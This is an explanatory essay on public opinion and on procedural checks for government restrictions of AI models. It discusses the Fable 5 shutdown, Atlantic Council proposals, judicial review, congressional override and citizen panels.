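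In spring 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 US adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. This is better evidence of support for regulation than answers to a question about speed alone, because Gallup included the drawback of each option. It doesn't show which rules people had in mind.

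A majority can't settle whether a particular rule is proportionate. The 64% probably includes people who want a ban on superintelligence and people who only want labels on fake videos. The necessity test also depends on technical facts that respondents can't be expected to know. Rights also protect people the majority may dislike, so even 90% support would not justify giving the police everyone's chatbot conversations.

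Polls are more relevant to the balancing step. Even if experts agreed that a model had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster, their expertise would not settle whether the public should accept that risk for better medicines. Legislators should take people's answers to that question seriously, especially answers from those who would bear the risk.

### Ways to limit the power

For cases like the Fable 5 shutdown, the Atlantic Council would have the government publish its criteria and give written findings. The company could appeal, and emergency orders would have a time limit.

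| | What happened to Fable 5 | What the Atlantic Council proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | None published | Public criteria, with a threshold for how severe a risk must be |
| Notice | Reportedly as little as 90 minutes | A notice period fixed in advance |
| Reasons | A letter without details | A written finding of broad, ongoing harm |
| Role of Congress | No required report known | The finding reaches committees within 48 hours |
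| Challenge | Private negotiation | An appeal |
| Duration | No known expiry date; 19 days in practice | 30 days unless renewed with new evidence |

Publishing reasons would have helped most, because nobody can contest a decision without knowing why officials made it. Officials could keep the details of a bypass technique secret and still publish how serious they thought it was. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (9 September 2026), which Americans for Responsible Innovation posted, asked Trump to publish the review framework itself. The advocates accepted that the administration wants AI to be safe and innovative, but objected to the secrecy.

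Judicial review puts the decision before a judge who does not work for the president. But it can be slow, and judges tend to defer to officials on national security. A new right of appeal might also achieve little unless Congress removed the exemption in the export-control statute.

Expiry dates make officials justify a restriction again if they want to keep it. A 30-day limit would not have shortened a 19-day shutdown, but it would have weakened the government's position in the negotiations. Expiry dates could help with statutes too, since a computing threshold can become obsolete in two years. But a useful rule could lapse if a divided legislature can't agree to renew it.

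Conner also suggests that Congress should be able to override a restriction. This power would be limited, because since *INS v. Chadha* (1983) Congress has needed a new law to cancel an executive decision. The president can veto that law, and overcoming the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. If a restriction instead expired unless Congress approved it, the president would need a majority in both houses to keep it in force.

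The Atlantic Council also proposes separating testing from the power to restrict models. CAISI would evaluate models, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau could act only on CAISI's written finding. This would be a real check if the evaluators were independent, but their independence is harder to believe now that CAISI officials report informally to the White House, as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes.

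*Citizen panels* are better suited to questions of value. In 2024 the Belgian government brought together 60 randomly chosen people for three weekends to discuss AI. Unlike respondents to a telephone poll, panel members can question experts and hear from people who would be harmed. But a panel of 60 could easily differ from the country by ten percentage points on a close question, and its members don't answer to voters. Panels are also too slow for urgent decisions, such as whether to shut down a model. A panel could advise Parliament on how much discrimination to tolerate in recruitment software or how much privacy to give up for safety.
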